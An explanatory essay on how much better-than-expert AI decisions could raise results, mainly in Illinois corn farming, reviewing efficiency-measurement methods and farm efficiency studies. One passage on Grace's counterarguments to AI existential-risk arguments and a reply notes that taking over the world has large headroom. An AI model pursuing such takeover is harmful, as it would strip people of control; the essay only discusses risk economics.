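# How much better than expert practice superhuman AI decisions could be in farming, trucking and medicine

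## What is decision headroom, and why does it matter?

Decision headroom is the extra value that better choices alone could produce in a line of work, with inputs, information and technology unchanged. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because it limits how much a system could improve results through better judgment alone. That limit may be small in some lines of work, though many people expect a system with better judgment than any human to get much better results almost everywhere. People have grown corn, hauled freight and treated the sick for generations, and many of them bear the consequences of their mistakes. If they have already found most of the good choices, even an excellent AI system could add little by choosing better.

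### One acre of corn

Schnitkey and Paulson (2026), agricultural economists at the University of Illinois, drew up a 2027 budget for an acre of good land in central Illinois, planted to corn after a year of soybeans. They expect 245 bushels at $5.00 each and $17 of government payments, for total revenue of $1,242. Seed, fertilizer, machinery, interest and other non-land costs come to $885, and land costs $321. That would leave the farmer $36, or about 3% of revenue.

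AI could raise that $36 in five ways, and only the first two count as decision headroom. It could help the farmer copy what the best farms nearby already do. It could choose better than any farmer ever has, using only what farmers can already know. It could gather new information, for instance from sensors that show which corner of a field is short of nitrogen. It could bring new technology, such as a higher-yielding hybrid. Or it could do work that the farm now pays people to do.

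The last route, cheaper labor, would add little on this farm. Hired labor costs $28 an acre, so a machine that replaced all of it for free would add $28. The costs don't include the farmer's own hours, which the $36 return has to pay for. Decisions can matter more than labor savings. On the same land, Schnitkey and Paulson expect corn planted after corn to lose $29 an acre, which is $65 worse than corn after soybeans. But most Illinois farmers already get that $65 by rotating their crops, so it doesn't count as headroom, which is the gain that remains after farmers make the choices already known to be good.

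The routes are not always easy to tell apart. A farmer who buys a smaller tractor has changed an input, but choosing what to buy at current prices is still a decision. The land, the products on sale and their prices stay fixed. Information is harder to classify. A soil test that nobody has taken would be new information, but a published field trial that the farmer never had time to read was already available, so a system that uses it has improved the decision.

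### Two gaps

Decision headroom has two parts, which call for different evidence. The gap to the best peer is the distance between a typical producer and the best producers in the data. The gap to the feasible optimum is the distance between current practice and the best decisions anyone could make with the same information, even if no human has ever made them.

Farm records give an initial measure of how much profits differ among peers. *The Characteristics of Higher Profit Farms in Illinois* (Zwilling, 2026) compared the most and least profitable thirds of the state's grain farms over 2006–2025. After a charge for the family's own labor and capital, the top third earned $232 to $258 an acre more, depending on the region, mainly because their costs were lower. *How Do Differences Between High and Low Profit Farms Change with Income?* (Zwilling, 2026) found a gap on good central Illinois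 soils of $232 an acre in low-income years and $304 in high-income years.

These figures overstate what better decisions would bring to an ordinary farm, because they compare the top farms with the bottom ones and the typical farm lies in between. The top farms were also larger by some 270 to 490 acres, which let them spread machinery costs over more land, and some farms probably ranked at the top only because they were lucky. *What Makes a Top Third Farm* (Gleason, 2017) reports a much smaller gap from a University of Illinois study that compared farms within one county to limit the influence of weather. High-return farms there had costs $45 an acre below those of the average group, mostly because of lower machinery depreciation and interest.

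An extra $45 would more than double the farmer's $36 but equal less than 4% of the acre's revenue, though the comparison is rough because it sets a 2017 figure against a 2027 budget. A farmer deciding whether to pay for an AI adviser cares about the gain relative to the $36, while a forecast of national output depends on something much closer to the gain as a share of revenue.

The gap to the feasible optimum is harder to observe, because comparing farms cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. If every grower in a county applies too much nitrogen, the best of them will still look efficient. Hindsight does not measure the gap either. Paulson, Schnitkey and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Crop Budgets for 2027*, note that a $0.50 change in the corn price shifts returns by more than $100 an acre. The extra profit a farmer could make by knowing next autumn's price this spring is not headroom,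 because nobody knows that price. It reflects irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that no decision-maker could predict from the information available.

### What "superhuman" means here

Here, a superhuman AI is one that makes better decisions than the best human experts in the field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, however, reserves "superintelligence" for systems more capable than large organizations of humans. That stricter standard fits science better than it fits decisions that one farmer or one doctor makes alone.

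The word "superhuman" also blurs the difference between better and cheaper. The essay *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* distinguishes how well a system performs from how much effort it uses. Its example is o3, now an old OpenAI model, which scored 87.5% on a test where the average paid online worker got about 64%. To get that score, o3 produced text equal to 5,700 copies of *War and Peace*, at a cost above most people's annual salary. Another system could be no better than a good expert but cost pennies. On farms, such a system would mainly help growers catch up with their best peers, by giving everyone the advice that only the best-run farms now get, while outperforming the best growers would take a stronger system.

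An AI system could consistently outperform experts without improving results by much. For example, it could beat every agronomist in Illinois every season, as chess programs beat every grandmaster, and still add only two dollars an acre.

### Grace's account of headroom

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, is the best-known short treatment of the question. Grace was looking for weaknesses in the argument that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. She thought one weakness was that AI can vastly surpass people at a task only if there is ample room above human level, and nobody had established how much room there is in the domains that matter.

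She expects little headroom where people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. No machine can win at tic-tac-toe more often than the best humans do. She also expects little where people already collect most of the value. She supposes, for example, that forks are already 95% as good as they can be. A machine might improve them more than twice as fast as human designers, but it could not make a fork twice as good. Finally, she expects little headroom in some very hard tasks, where better performance quickly becomes intractable because the computation grows too fast or the system is chaotic. For example, she doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

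She expects a lot of headroom in four kinds of task. The first is contests, where the value of a performance depends on beating an opponent, so extra skill remains valuable as long as the opponent keeps up. The second is work where doing the job twice as fast is twice as good and thinking takes up the time. The third is tasks where theory suggests that the best possible performance is far better than any yet seen. Chess may be one, though she says she does not know. The fourth is tasks that people do by clumsy means. Before calculators existed, one could have predicted that machines would outdo people at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in mind. She suspects that other kinds of thought are just as makeshift, and reports that she seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about macroeconomics.

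She guesses that there is "a lot" of headroom, but says this isn't obvious. She gives no numbers, and real professions mix her categories. A corn grower faces chaotic weather, uses equipment that is probably as mature as the fork, and competes with neighbors for rented land. Matching several hundred loads to several hundred trucks looks more like arithmetic before calculators.

Grace notes that an AI system can beat people at a zero-sum game without getting more out of the game than people ever did. This matters for economics. If every farmer in a county gets better advice on what to bid for land, rents may change but the land grows no more corn, whereas if every farmer learns to grow the same crop with less fertilizer, there is a net saving. In a later post, *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, Grace (2026) went further and argued that more capability does harm in some domains. For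 example, a negotiator with limited authority to make concessions cannot give everything away.

She also sketched a world in which headroom is small. Much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance, and superb virtual prosecutors face superb virtual defense attorneys. Better commercial decisions add some value everywhere, but most products had already reached much of their potential. Science has a brief golden age, but progress is very fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and she does not count medicine among them.

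Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, found this part of Grace's case unconvincing. They thought it very clear that some economically valuable tasks have lots of headroom, and that taking over the world does too. Their argument for danger does not need most tasks to be like that. This seems right, because a claim about danger can rest on the single domain with the most headroom. But a claim about economic output depends on the average headroom across everything people produce, weighted by size. Evidence from farms, trucks and clinics bears mainly on that average.

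### Does competition use up the room?

There is a case for expecting little headroom in mature, competitive professions, meaning those with long experience, regular feedback and rivals who profit from others' mistakes. People in these professions have tried many alternatives and can roughly tell from the results which ones worked. Those who keep choosing badly lose land, customers or credit to those who choose well, and newcomers copy the survivors. A practice can spread this way even if nobody understands why it works. Thin margins also leave little room for waste. At margins like those in Illinois, a farmer who wastes $40 an acre on fertilizer turns a $36 profit into a loss.

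There is good evidence that the process happens. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a survey of research on individual businesses, reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive, almost regardless of country, period or industry.

The same survey reports that in the average narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. These differences last, since a plant's productivity in one year strongly predicts its productivity the next. Not all of the gap comes from decision-making. Productivity here means whatever output the measured inputs fail to explain, so it also reflects better workers and other advantages missing from the data. Still, the gap would be smaller and shorter-lived if plants quickly copied their more productive rivals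 or drove less productive ones out of business.

Management practices differ even within a company. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 32,000 US manufacturing plants, found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. Differences in management accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity. Inefficient firms may also survive. *Natural selection*, a review of studies on efficiency and firm survival, notes that some theories do not predict that they will be the ones to leave the market.

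Economists disagree about how competition raises productivity. Harvey Leibenstein argued in 1966 that firms under pressure try harder to cut costs, an effect he called X-efficiency. George Stigler objected a decade later that "motivation" was no substitute for economic reasoning, and it was hard to explain why a monopolist would want lower costs any less than other firms do. Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, studied the question using ready-mix concrete plants, which sell only in local markets because the concrete hardens in the truck. About a third of the plants disappeared between one five-year census and the next, so competition had ample opportunity to raise productivity by driving out weak plants. Yet he found no evidence that it did so. Instead, plants became more productive when they faced more rivals. This suggests that plants with few rivals had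 been missing improvements they could have made, and that headroom should be larger wherever competition is weak.

Slow feedback is another reason for doubt. A corn grower gets one harvest a year, and the results are noisy. On good central Illinois land split evenly between corn and soybeans, farmer returns have ranged from a loss of $47 an acre in 2023 to a gain of $314 in 2021, according to Paulson and colleagues. Suppose returns vary with a standard deviation of about $100, and a new planting rule is worth $20 an acre. A farmer would need about 200 years under each rule, old and new, before the difference reached two standard errors. Testing both rules in side-by-side strips of one field would take far fewer years, because the strips share the same weather and prices. But strips can't test many other decisions, such as when to sell the crop or replace a combine.

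The three trades differ considerably on these points. Trucking comes closest to the textbook picture, because carriers see their fuel bills and empty miles within days and customers can switch carriers. Farmers face fierce competition, but government payments and subsidized crop insurance reduce their losses in a bad year. Medicine is furthest from the textbook picture, because doctors often never learn how a patient fared, patients can seldom judge their care, insurers pay much of the bill, and licensing keeps out would-be competitors. Medicine is mature but only partly competitive, so the argument from competition is weaker there.

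### Why the size of the gap matters

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. Decision headroom is one part of the answer. In growth forecasts, it limits how much better choices can add without new technology or cheaper labor. That gain is a level effect, a one-time rise in output. Many forecasts rely on other sources of growth. Jones and Tonetti, for example, model growth that comes from machines taking over tasks from people, and Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes most of the value to automating work across the whole economy. Small headroom would not rule out growth from automation, but it would count against any forecast that also assumes large gains from better judgment. Headroom is less directly linked to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly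 human ability to far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether abilities will grow steadily or exponentially as computing power expands. Headroom limits how much those abilities can improve results, so abilities might climb steeply while corn yields hardly move. The investor Clifford Sosin, quoted in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, thinks something like this has already happened, and that superintelligence arrived and proved "kind of incremental". Little headroom would produce that impression, but so would slow adoption, and only measurements in each field can show which is responsible.

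## How do economists measure the distance from best practice?

Most measurements of the gap between a business and its best peer start from an idea the economist Michael Farrell published in 1957. He drew a frontier, the most output a given set of inputs can yield, and scored each business by how far it fell short. According to a dictionary entry by Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004), *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement*, the idea spread slowly until the 1970s. Regulators now use it to oversee public utilities, and the World Health Organization adopted it to monitor its members' health systems.

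### Farrell's three scores

Suppose a farm spends $100 on fertilizer and machinery to grow its corn. The best farms that use the two in the same proportions could grow as much corn with 20% less of each. The farm's technical efficiency is then 0.80, and matching those farms would cut its bill to $80.

The first farm may also be using its inputs in the wrong proportions for current prices. If an efficient farm with less fertilizer and more machinery could grow the same corn for $72, the first farm's allocative efficiency would be 72/80, or 0.90. Farrell multiplied the two scores to get overall efficiency, here 0.72, which equals the lowest possible cost divided by the actual cost.

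*The Frontier Production Function* (King, 1980) reproduces the diagram behind these definitions. Each farm is a point whose coordinates are the amounts of two inputs it uses per unit of output, so farms that use less of both lie closer to the origin. The frontier is a curve with no farms between it and the origin. A straight line from the origin to a farm meets this curve, and technical efficiency is the distance from the origin to the meeting point divided by the distance from the origin to the farm.

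King also describes an image from the economist Wassily Leontief, in which each producer is a hatpin stuck in a table. The pin's position shows the producer's inputs, and its height shows the output. A sheet thrown over the pins rests on the tallest ones and forms the frontier. The shorter pins that don't touch it are the inefficient producers. However, a pin may be tall because the producer had good weather.

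### Separating luck from inefficiency

In 1977 two teams independently proposed a way to allow for luck, now known as stochastic frontier analysis. One paper was by Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, and the other by Meeusen and van den Broeck (1977), *Efficiency Estimation from Cobb-Douglas Production Functions with Composed Error*. For a producer with output y and inputs x, the model is

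ln y = f(x) + v − u

Here f(x) is the logarithm of what a fully efficient producer would make from those inputs with neutral luck. The term v is luck, including errors in measuring output. It can be positive or negative and usually follows a normal bell curve. The term u is inefficiency and is never below zero. It often follows a half-normal distribution, which is a bell curve centered on zero with its left half folded onto its right. Because the model uses logarithms, the technical efficiency score is e⁻ᵘ, so a farm with u = 0.22 scores 0.80.

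Aigner and colleagues illustrated the difference with a farmer who loses a crop to drought or storm. Their method treats the loss as bad luck, where earlier methods would have treated it as inefficiency.

Economists cannot observe u or v directly, so they rely on the shape of the data. Good and bad luck should scatter producers evenly around the frontier line, but inefficiency can only push them below it. If the scatter has a longer tail on the low side, economists attribute the asymmetry to inefficiency. They then choose the line and the spreads of u and v that make the observed outputs most probable.

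Schmidt and Sickles (1984), in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data*, conceded that not everyone would accept lopsidedness as evidence of inefficiency. There is good reason to doubt it in farming, where hail can destroy a crop but no weather can double a good one. Luck alone may therefore produce a long tail of poor harvests, which economists using the method would mistake for bad management.

The first tests found almost no inefficiency. Aigner and colleagues applied the model to US agriculture in 48 states over 1960–65 and estimated average inefficiency at about 0.7%. But their data were averages per farm for whole states, which hide differences between neighbors, and they asked whether the result would hold for individual establishments. They also tested the method on simulated data. With 100 producers and a lot of noise, the average estimate of the variance parameter for inefficiency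 was about half the true value (0.29 instead of 0.55), so a score from a small sample can look precise and still be badly wrong.

### Scoring one farm

Once the model has been fitted, each producer has a total residual, e = v − u, which is its distance above or below the frontier line. For several years nobody knew how to split this residual for a single producer. Jondrow, Lovell and colleagues (1982), in *On the Estimation of Technical Inefficiency in the Stochastic Frontier Production Function*, solved the problem by asking what inefficiency to expect, given the residual. Write σᵤ for the standard deviation of the bell curve that was folded to make u, and σᵥ for that of luck. The teaching page *Stochastic Frontier Production Function* sets out the result, which amounts to

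m = −e × σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σᵥ²)

s = σᵤσᵥ / √(σᵤ² + σᵥ²)

expected u = m + s × φ(m/s) / Φ(m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. The first line assigns a share of the shortfall to inefficiency, and that share is larger when inefficiency varies more than luck does. The last term corrects for the fact that u cannot be negative.

A farm with a residual of −0.3 produced 26% less than the frontier line predicts. If σᵤ = 0.3 and σᵥ = 0.2, then m is 0.3 × 0.09/0.13, or 0.208, and s is 0.166. The correction adds 0.034, so expected inefficiency is 0.242 and the score is e⁻⁰·²⁴², or about 0.79. The remaining 0.06 of the 0.3 shortfall counts as bad luck. The same steps give the other rows below.

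| Total residual | Expected inefficiency | Implied luck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.42 | −0.18 | 0.66 |
| −0.3 | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.13 | +0.13 | 0.88 |
| +0.3 | 0.08 | +0.38 | 0.92 |

A farm exactly on the frontier line still scores only 0.88, because the score is an average over the possible explanations for its output. The farm may have been perfectly run in an ordinary year, or somewhat badly run in a lucky one. Since no farm can be run better than perfectly, the average falls below 1.

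The scores are given to two decimal places but are much less certain than that. For the farm that scores 0.79, the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.98, which covers both a badly run farm and a nearly perfect one. Adding more farms doesn't narrow the interval, because one year's harvest gives limited information about one farmer. The formula also leaves the farms in the same order as their raw residuals, so economists can use it to estimate how much luck there is overall but not to tell which farms had it.

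Luck matters less in some industries. Jondrow and colleagues scored 111 steam power plants, where the estimated standard deviation of luck, σᵥ, was only 0.06. The worst plant's score works out at 0.69, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.76.

### From a score to a gain

A score of 0.80 means the producer makes 80% of what the frontier allows. Reaching the frontier would raise output by 1/0.80 − 1, or 25%, with the same inputs. The producer could instead make its current output with 20% fewer inputs, but only if doubling all inputs would double output. Readers can easily confuse the 25% output gain with the 20% input saving.

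*A Meta Analysis of Farm Efficiency* (Bravo-Ureta, Jara-Rojas and colleagues, 2017) found an average efficiency score of 74.2% across 408 farm studies. It also distinguishes between a farm's distance from the frontier and technological change, which moves the frontier itself. A better crop hybrid, for example, raises what the best farms can grow and may lower other farms' scores until they adopt it.

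A farm that scored 0.80 on the acre of Illinois corn would grow 61 more bushels by reaching the frontier. Those bushels would be worth about $306, compared with an expected return of $36. That gain is more than the whole gap Zwilling found between the state's most and least profitable farms. It's hard to believe that an ordinary Illinois farmer could gain this much from better decisions alone. Either these farms score well above 0.80, or a score like that reflects a good deal besides decisions.

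### Data envelopment analysis

The main alternative, data envelopment analysis, stays closer to Farrell's approach and to Leontief's sheet. It joins the best observed producers with straight segments and measures every other producer against the resulting line. It often compares a farm with a blend of two or more top farms, because no single top farm uses inputs in the same proportions. The method doesn't require assuming a formula that links inputs to output, and it easily handles several outputs, such as a farm's grain and milk.

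However, this method makes no allowance for luck. Suppose all the farms in a county are perfectly run and differ only in luck, with the same σᵥ of 0.2 as before. If one farm has a year two standard deviations better than average, it becomes the frontier, and a similar farm with average luck scores e⁻⁰·⁴, or 0.67. We would wrongly conclude that the average farm could grow 49% more, when better decisions could add nothing. A larger sample can make this worse, because it is more likely to contain an extremely lucky farm.

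The method can also understate a farm's distance from best practice. If a farm's mix of inputs is so unusual that it has no close peers, it helps form the frontier and gets a perfect score however badly it is run. Bravo-Ureta and colleagues note that the scores depend on how many producers are in the data and how many inputs the analyst includes.

They expect supporters of the two methods to keep arguing. The stochastic frontier seems the better choice for farming because weather matters so much. Data envelopment analysis is easier to defend where luck averages out, as it might for a carrier that runs thousands of truckloads a year.

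### Why scores can overstate headroom

Both methods treat producers as equal if their recorded inputs are equal. Unless someone has recorded soil quality, an acre of poor soil counts the same as an acre of good soil, and the farmer on the poor soil looks inefficient. A hospital with sicker patients can look wasteful for the same reason.

Equipment can affect the efficiency score. Among the power plants, Jondrow and colleagues found that the 20 most efficient dated from 1959 on average, and the five least efficient from 1951. Some of the measured inefficiency was probably due to older machinery. A better manager could not have made a 1951 boiler perform like a 1959 one, but might have replaced it sooner.

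Bad records have a similar effect. If a farmer reports using fertilizer that is still in the shed, the farm appears to waste it. A stochastic frontier assigns much of the random error to luck, but it counts errors as inefficiency if they mostly run in one direction. Data envelopment analysis has no term for luck to absorb any of them.

It is harder to decide whether knowledge should count as an input. One could argue that if economists measured every input, including what each farmer knows, only luck would explain the remaining differences and nobody would be inefficient. But the scores would then be useless for judging an AI adviser, which might help mainly by applying knowledge that was already available.

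### Why scores can understate it

An efficiency score compares producers with one another, so it misses the mistakes that all of them make. Schmidt and Sickles, for instance, define the most efficient firm in the sample as 100% efficient. They show that this becomes accurate as the sample grows, provided that some firms are almost fully efficient. If all producers instead fall short of the frontier by at least some minimum amount, economists can learn the frontier's shape from the data but not its height, as Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2025) explain in *Assignment at the Frontier*.

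Most scores also leave out allocative errors. A farmer who spreads so much nitrogen that the last pounds cost more than the corn they add can still have a technical efficiency of 1, because no farm gets more corn from that much nitrogen. Such mistakes raise costs and cut profits just as technical ones do (Kumbhakar 1994). In the $100 example, the technical score includes $20 of savings but leaves out another $8. It also doesn't cover when the farmer sells the crop.

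These flaws affect different gaps, so they don't cancel out. Unmeasured differences in soil and equipment inflate the measured gap between a farm and its best peer, so a technical score of 0.80 probably exaggerates what the farm could gain by copying its neighbors' methods. Mistakes that all the farms make are part of the gap to the feasible optimum, which no efficiency score measures. If the average score is high, an AI could probably add little by spreading the best existing technique, but it might still add a lot by improving on that technique.

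### Following the same farms for years

Panel data, which are records of the same producers over several years, help economists separate luck from inefficiency. Suppose the farm in the example falls an average of 0.3 below the line over ten years, its inefficiency never changes, and each year's luck is independent. Its score is then about 0.75, and the 95% interval shrinks from 0.58–0.98 to 0.66–0.85.

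But a farm may fall short every year because its soil is poor. Early panel models counted every lasting difference between producers as inefficiency. In 2005 the economist William Greene proposed models that treat lasting differences as features of the farm and count only shortfalls that change over time as inefficiency. Neither rule fits decision headroom well, because the early one counts the effects of poor soil as inefficiency and Greene's leaves out lasting mistakes, such as using the wrong seeding rate for 20 years. Kumbhakar, Lien and Hardaker (2011), in *Technical efficiency in competing panel data models*, complained that economists offered "hardly any economic rationale" for choosing either.

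Tsionas and Kumbhakar (2014), among others, proposed splitting the residual into four parts, in *Firm-heterogeneity, persistent and transient technical inefficiency*. The first is the producer's fixed circumstances, such as soil. The second is persistent inefficiency, such as a bad habit that never changes. The third is passing inefficiency, such as a badly timed spraying one summer, and the fourth is luck.

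This matches the question about headroom much better, since both kinds of inefficiency count as headroom and the other two parts don't. But soil and lifelong habits both stay the same from year to year, so more years of data cannot separate them. The model again has to rely on the shape of the distributions, assuming that fixed circumstances scatter farms evenly around the average and that persistent inefficiency only pulls them down. If a district has mostly decent land and a few very poor fields, the model will attribute the poor fields' low output to inefficient farming.

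Efficiency estimates can vary widely with the choice of model, even when the data are the same. Alem (2018), in *Effects of model specification, short-run, and long-run inefficiency*, fitted seven panel models to records from 455 Norwegian crop farms from 1991 to 2013 to estimate cost efficiency, the lowest possible cost of a farm's output divided by what the farm actually spent. The scores ranged from 53% to 95% depending on the model. Better management could therefore cut costs by 47% according to the lowest score, but by only 5% according to the highest. Any single efficiency score used to estimate the headroom in farming depends on the model's assumptions about what counts as bad management.

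### When inefficiency depends on inputs

The basic model also makes the doubtful assumption that inefficiency is unrelated to the inputs a producer uses. Schmidt and Sickles objected that a firm that knows how inefficient it is should consider this when choosing its inputs. Good farm managers, for example, may rent more land. Big farms then do well partly because they are well managed, but the model wrongly attributes some of their success to size. Lien, Kumbhakar and Alem (2018) added a correction to the four-part model in *Endogeneity, heterogeneity, and determinants of inefficiency in Norwegian crop-producing farms*, but the correction assumes that farms maximize their return on what they spend.

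Ben-Moshe and Genesove let the whole distribution of inefficiency change with inputs, and assume only that some producers at every input level come arbitrarily close to full efficiency. Without luck, the highest output seen at each input level would then be the frontier, regardless of why producers chose those inputs. To allow for luck, they estimate the average, spread and lopsidedness of output at each input level, and use these to work out how far the frontier lies above the average.

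Ben-Moshe and Genesove tried their method on Chinese manufacturers in 28 industries, using 2000–2006 data with about 32,000 observations per industry. In food processing, average inefficiency was 0.67 under the standard stochastic frontier and 0.90 under the new method. A factory with average inefficiency would score 0.51 by the first estimate and 0.41 by the second. In clothing, the two estimates were 0.02 and 2.66, equivalent to scores of 0.98 and 0.07. Ben-Moshe and Genesove don't defend the 2.66 figure. Few firms in industries like clothing seem to operate near the frontier, so its estimated position depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions. Their method even implied that clothing firms with more capital produce slightly less.

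For such cases they derived a minimum for average inefficiency without locating the frontier. Inefficiency cannot be negative, so if it varies a lot between firms, its average can be close to zero only if most firms are nearly efficient and a few are very inefficient. Without that long tail, the average must be at least as large as the standard deviation. The estimated minimum was 0.64 or more in every industry, which means a typical factory makes at most about half of what the frontier allows.

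Better decisions might close only a small part of this large gap, because the estimate measures only capital and labor as inputs and counts every lasting difference between factories as inefficiency. A factory with newer machines, or one that processes more purchased material with the same staff, would look better managed. The figure is a minimum for the differences that capital and labor don't explain.

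## How far are farmers from the best they could do?

The average farm scores 74.2% for technical efficiency in a review by Bravo-Ureta and colleagues. The review covers 408 studies published in English-language journals between 1981 and mid-2014, which supplied 900 estimates because many tried several methods. If the score measured decisions alone, better decisions could raise an average farm's output by 35%.

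Commercial farms in rich countries score only a little better than other farms on closeness to the frontier, even though they are the best example of a mature, competitive profession in farming. They sell into large markets and can draw on decades of records and research.

| Group | Estimates | Average score | Output gain from reaching the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 138 | 78.9% | 27% |
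| Western Europe and Oceania | 302 | 76.8% | 30% |
| Asia | 255 | 74.9% | 34% |
| Eastern Europe | 30 | 72.7% | 38% |
| Africa | 103 | 68.3% | 46% |
| Latin America | 72 | 61.7% | 62% |
| High-income countries | 447 | 77.5% | 29% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 154 | 67.4% | 48% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 202 | 72.4% | 38% |
| Low-income countries | 97 | 74.1% | 35% |
| Dairy | 211 | 80.9% | 24% |
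| Maize | 29 | 76.2% | 31% |
| Wheat | 37 | 74.4% | 34% |
| Crops and livestock | 372 | 69.5% | 44% |

Each study compares farms only with others in its own sample, usually within one country, so the scores in the table show how far farms fall short of the best local ones. Farms in low-income countries score 74.1%, not far below those in rich countries. Rich-country farms therefore seem to trail the best farms around them by nearly as much as poor-country farms do, but the scores don't show how well run the two groups are relative to each other.

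For the same reason, the scores are a poor measure of progress. An earlier review of 126 studies, Bravo-Ureta, Rivas and Thiam (2002), *A Meta-Analysis of Technical Efficiency in Farming*, found an average score of 76.7%, and 79.7% in high-income countries. Scores can stay flat while farming improves, as long as the best farms improve along with the rest. The OECD's *Evaluating dynamics, sources and drivers of productivity growth at the farm level* found that technical change, which moves the frontier, was a major source of productivity growth in most of its samples of European crop farms.

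Dairy farms score highest. Bravo-Ureta and colleagues found that dairy studies report scores 6.5 percentage points higher than other studies, even after allowing for region and method. One likely reason is that a dairy farmer can see the effect of a change in feed within days, while a corn grower waits until harvest. Weather also affects dairy cows less than corn, so researchers are less likely to mistake bad luck for bad management.

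Farms' efficiency scores depend about as much on a study's method as on the continent. Other things equal, studies that allowed for luck gave scores about 6 points higher than studies that didn't, and African farms scored about 6 points lower than those in Western Europe and Oceania. *Meta-regression Analysis of Technical (In)Efficiency in Agriculture* (2021), a newer review of 166 estimates published from 2010 to 2017, also found that scores depend on data and method, and that farms in developed countries are the least inefficient.

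### Lasting and passing inefficiency

Some recent studies of European farms separate persistent from passing inefficiency. *Transient and persistent technical efficiency and its determinants* (Addo and Salhofer, 2022) does this for 239 Austrian crop farms over 2003–2017. The average farm scored 0.96 for persistent efficiency and 0.91 for passing efficiency. Multiplying the two gives an overall score of 0.87, so the average farm could have produced about 15% more, half the gain implied by the average score for Western Europe and Oceania.

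Even the 15% probably includes shortfalls that no decision could have prevented. Farms at higher altitudes and on poorer soil had lower persistent scores, as one would expect if the scores partly reflected the land. The passing score may also partly reflect bad weather.

Rules can also make a farm look inefficient. Addo and Salhofer found lower short-term efficiency scores on farms that received more subsidies. But in 2017 about 37% of the subsidies to Austrian crop farms were environmental payments, which often require farmers to use less chemical fertilizer or to plant cover crops. A farmer who follows these rules may grow less on purpose.

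More education had no detectable effect on persistent efficiency. This is weak evidence that the lasting gap is not due to a lack of textbook knowledge, which an AI adviser could easily supply. Technical progress raised output by about 2.2% a year, so closing the entire gap would have raised output by as much as a little over six years of that progress.

Other estimates of efficiency are much lower. *Determinants of Persistent and Transient Technical Efficiency of Milk Production in EU* reports an overall score of only 68% for dairy farms over 2004–2017, with more persistent than transient inefficiency. Persistent inefficiency also varied a lot between regions, so climate, land and national rules may explain part of it. Weak competition may also explain some of it. *Impact of public subsidies on persistent and transient technical efficiency*, a study of French farms with both crops and livestock,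 found that subsidies were associated with more inefficiency of both kinds, and suggests that subsidies make farmers slower to change how they manage their farms.

The statistical assumptions can change the answer just as much. *Are European Farms Equally Efficient?* (Makieła, Marzec and colleagues, 2025) used 4,446 yearly records of EU crop farms, each an average for one region and size class. Two standard models gave average scores of 0.94 and 0.96, which would leave almost nothing to gain. The researchers considered this "just nonsense" because earlier studies had found evidence of inefficiency. The standard models detect inefficiency from a long tail of poor performers, but these records had a longer tail on the high side.

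They then tried more flexible assumptions about luck and inefficiency. The best-fitting model gave an average score of 0.80, and the averages across all the models ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. Depending on the model, the average farm could produce between 1% and 40% more. The best-fitting model and the standard ones ranked the farms very similarly, though. An AI company could use such scores to find the farms most likely to need help, but not to work out what the help would be worth.

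### How much of the spread is real?

Suppose a farmer grows maize on two plots in the same season, and one yields twice as much per day of work. The same farmer managed both, so differences in skill can't explain the gap. More likely explanations are better soil, a pest that attacked only one plot, or a mistake in the records.

Gollin and Udry (2021), in *Heterogeneity, Measurement Error, and Misallocation*, used this idea to test how much of the spread in farm productivity is real. They studied small farms in Tanzania and Uganda, where most farmers work several plots with hand tools and little fertilizer. Their method assumes that farmers divide land and labor sensibly among their own plots, so the remaining differences between one farmer's plots show how much spread arises without any difference in skill.

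In the raw data from Tanzania, a plot at the 90th percentile was 14.8 times as productive as one at the 10th. After Gollin and Udry corrected for measurement error and for shocks late in the season, the ratio fell to 5.9. In Uganda it fell from 14.4 to 3.6. Gollin and Udry concluded that late shocks, measurement error and differences in land and other inputs account for as much as 70% of the variance in measured productivity.

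Aragón, Restuccia and Rud (2021) replied in *Heterogeneity, Measurement Error, and Misallocation in African Agriculture* that this overstates the problem, because plots are much harder to measure than farms. A farmer may know how much fertilizer the household bought but not how much went on each plot. In the Ugandan data, adding up each household's plots removed about 40% of the variance. When the researchers followed whole farms over time instead, they estimated that measurement error accounted for only 10–17% of the variation in their measure of misallocation, the extent to which land and labor are not with the farmers who would use them best.

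They also calculated that, even with Gollin and Udry's corrected figures, moving land and labor to the best farmers across Uganda would raise output by 566%. That number is hard to take literally, but it shows that a large spread can remain even after a large correction.

The reply is probably the better guide to measurement error in efficiency scores, because most efficiency studies score whole farms. But the 10–17% leaves out differences in land that persist from year to year, and these clearly affect the scores. *Composite effects of human, natural and social capitals on sustainable food-crop farming* (Nguyen-Anh, Hoang-Duc and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of food-crop farms in Sub-Saharan Africa and found that technical efficiency depends partly on temperature and elevation, which farmers can do little about.

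Measurement error should matter less in rich countries, where commercial farmers keep accounts for the bank and the tax office, and buyers weigh their grain. Even in Uganda, Aragón and colleagues found that errors in reported land size nearly disappeared on the largest farms. Unrecorded differences in soil remain much more of a problem in rich countries, since farm accounts don't record how well fields drain. Local storms also remain a problem, though many studies already partly adjust for luck.

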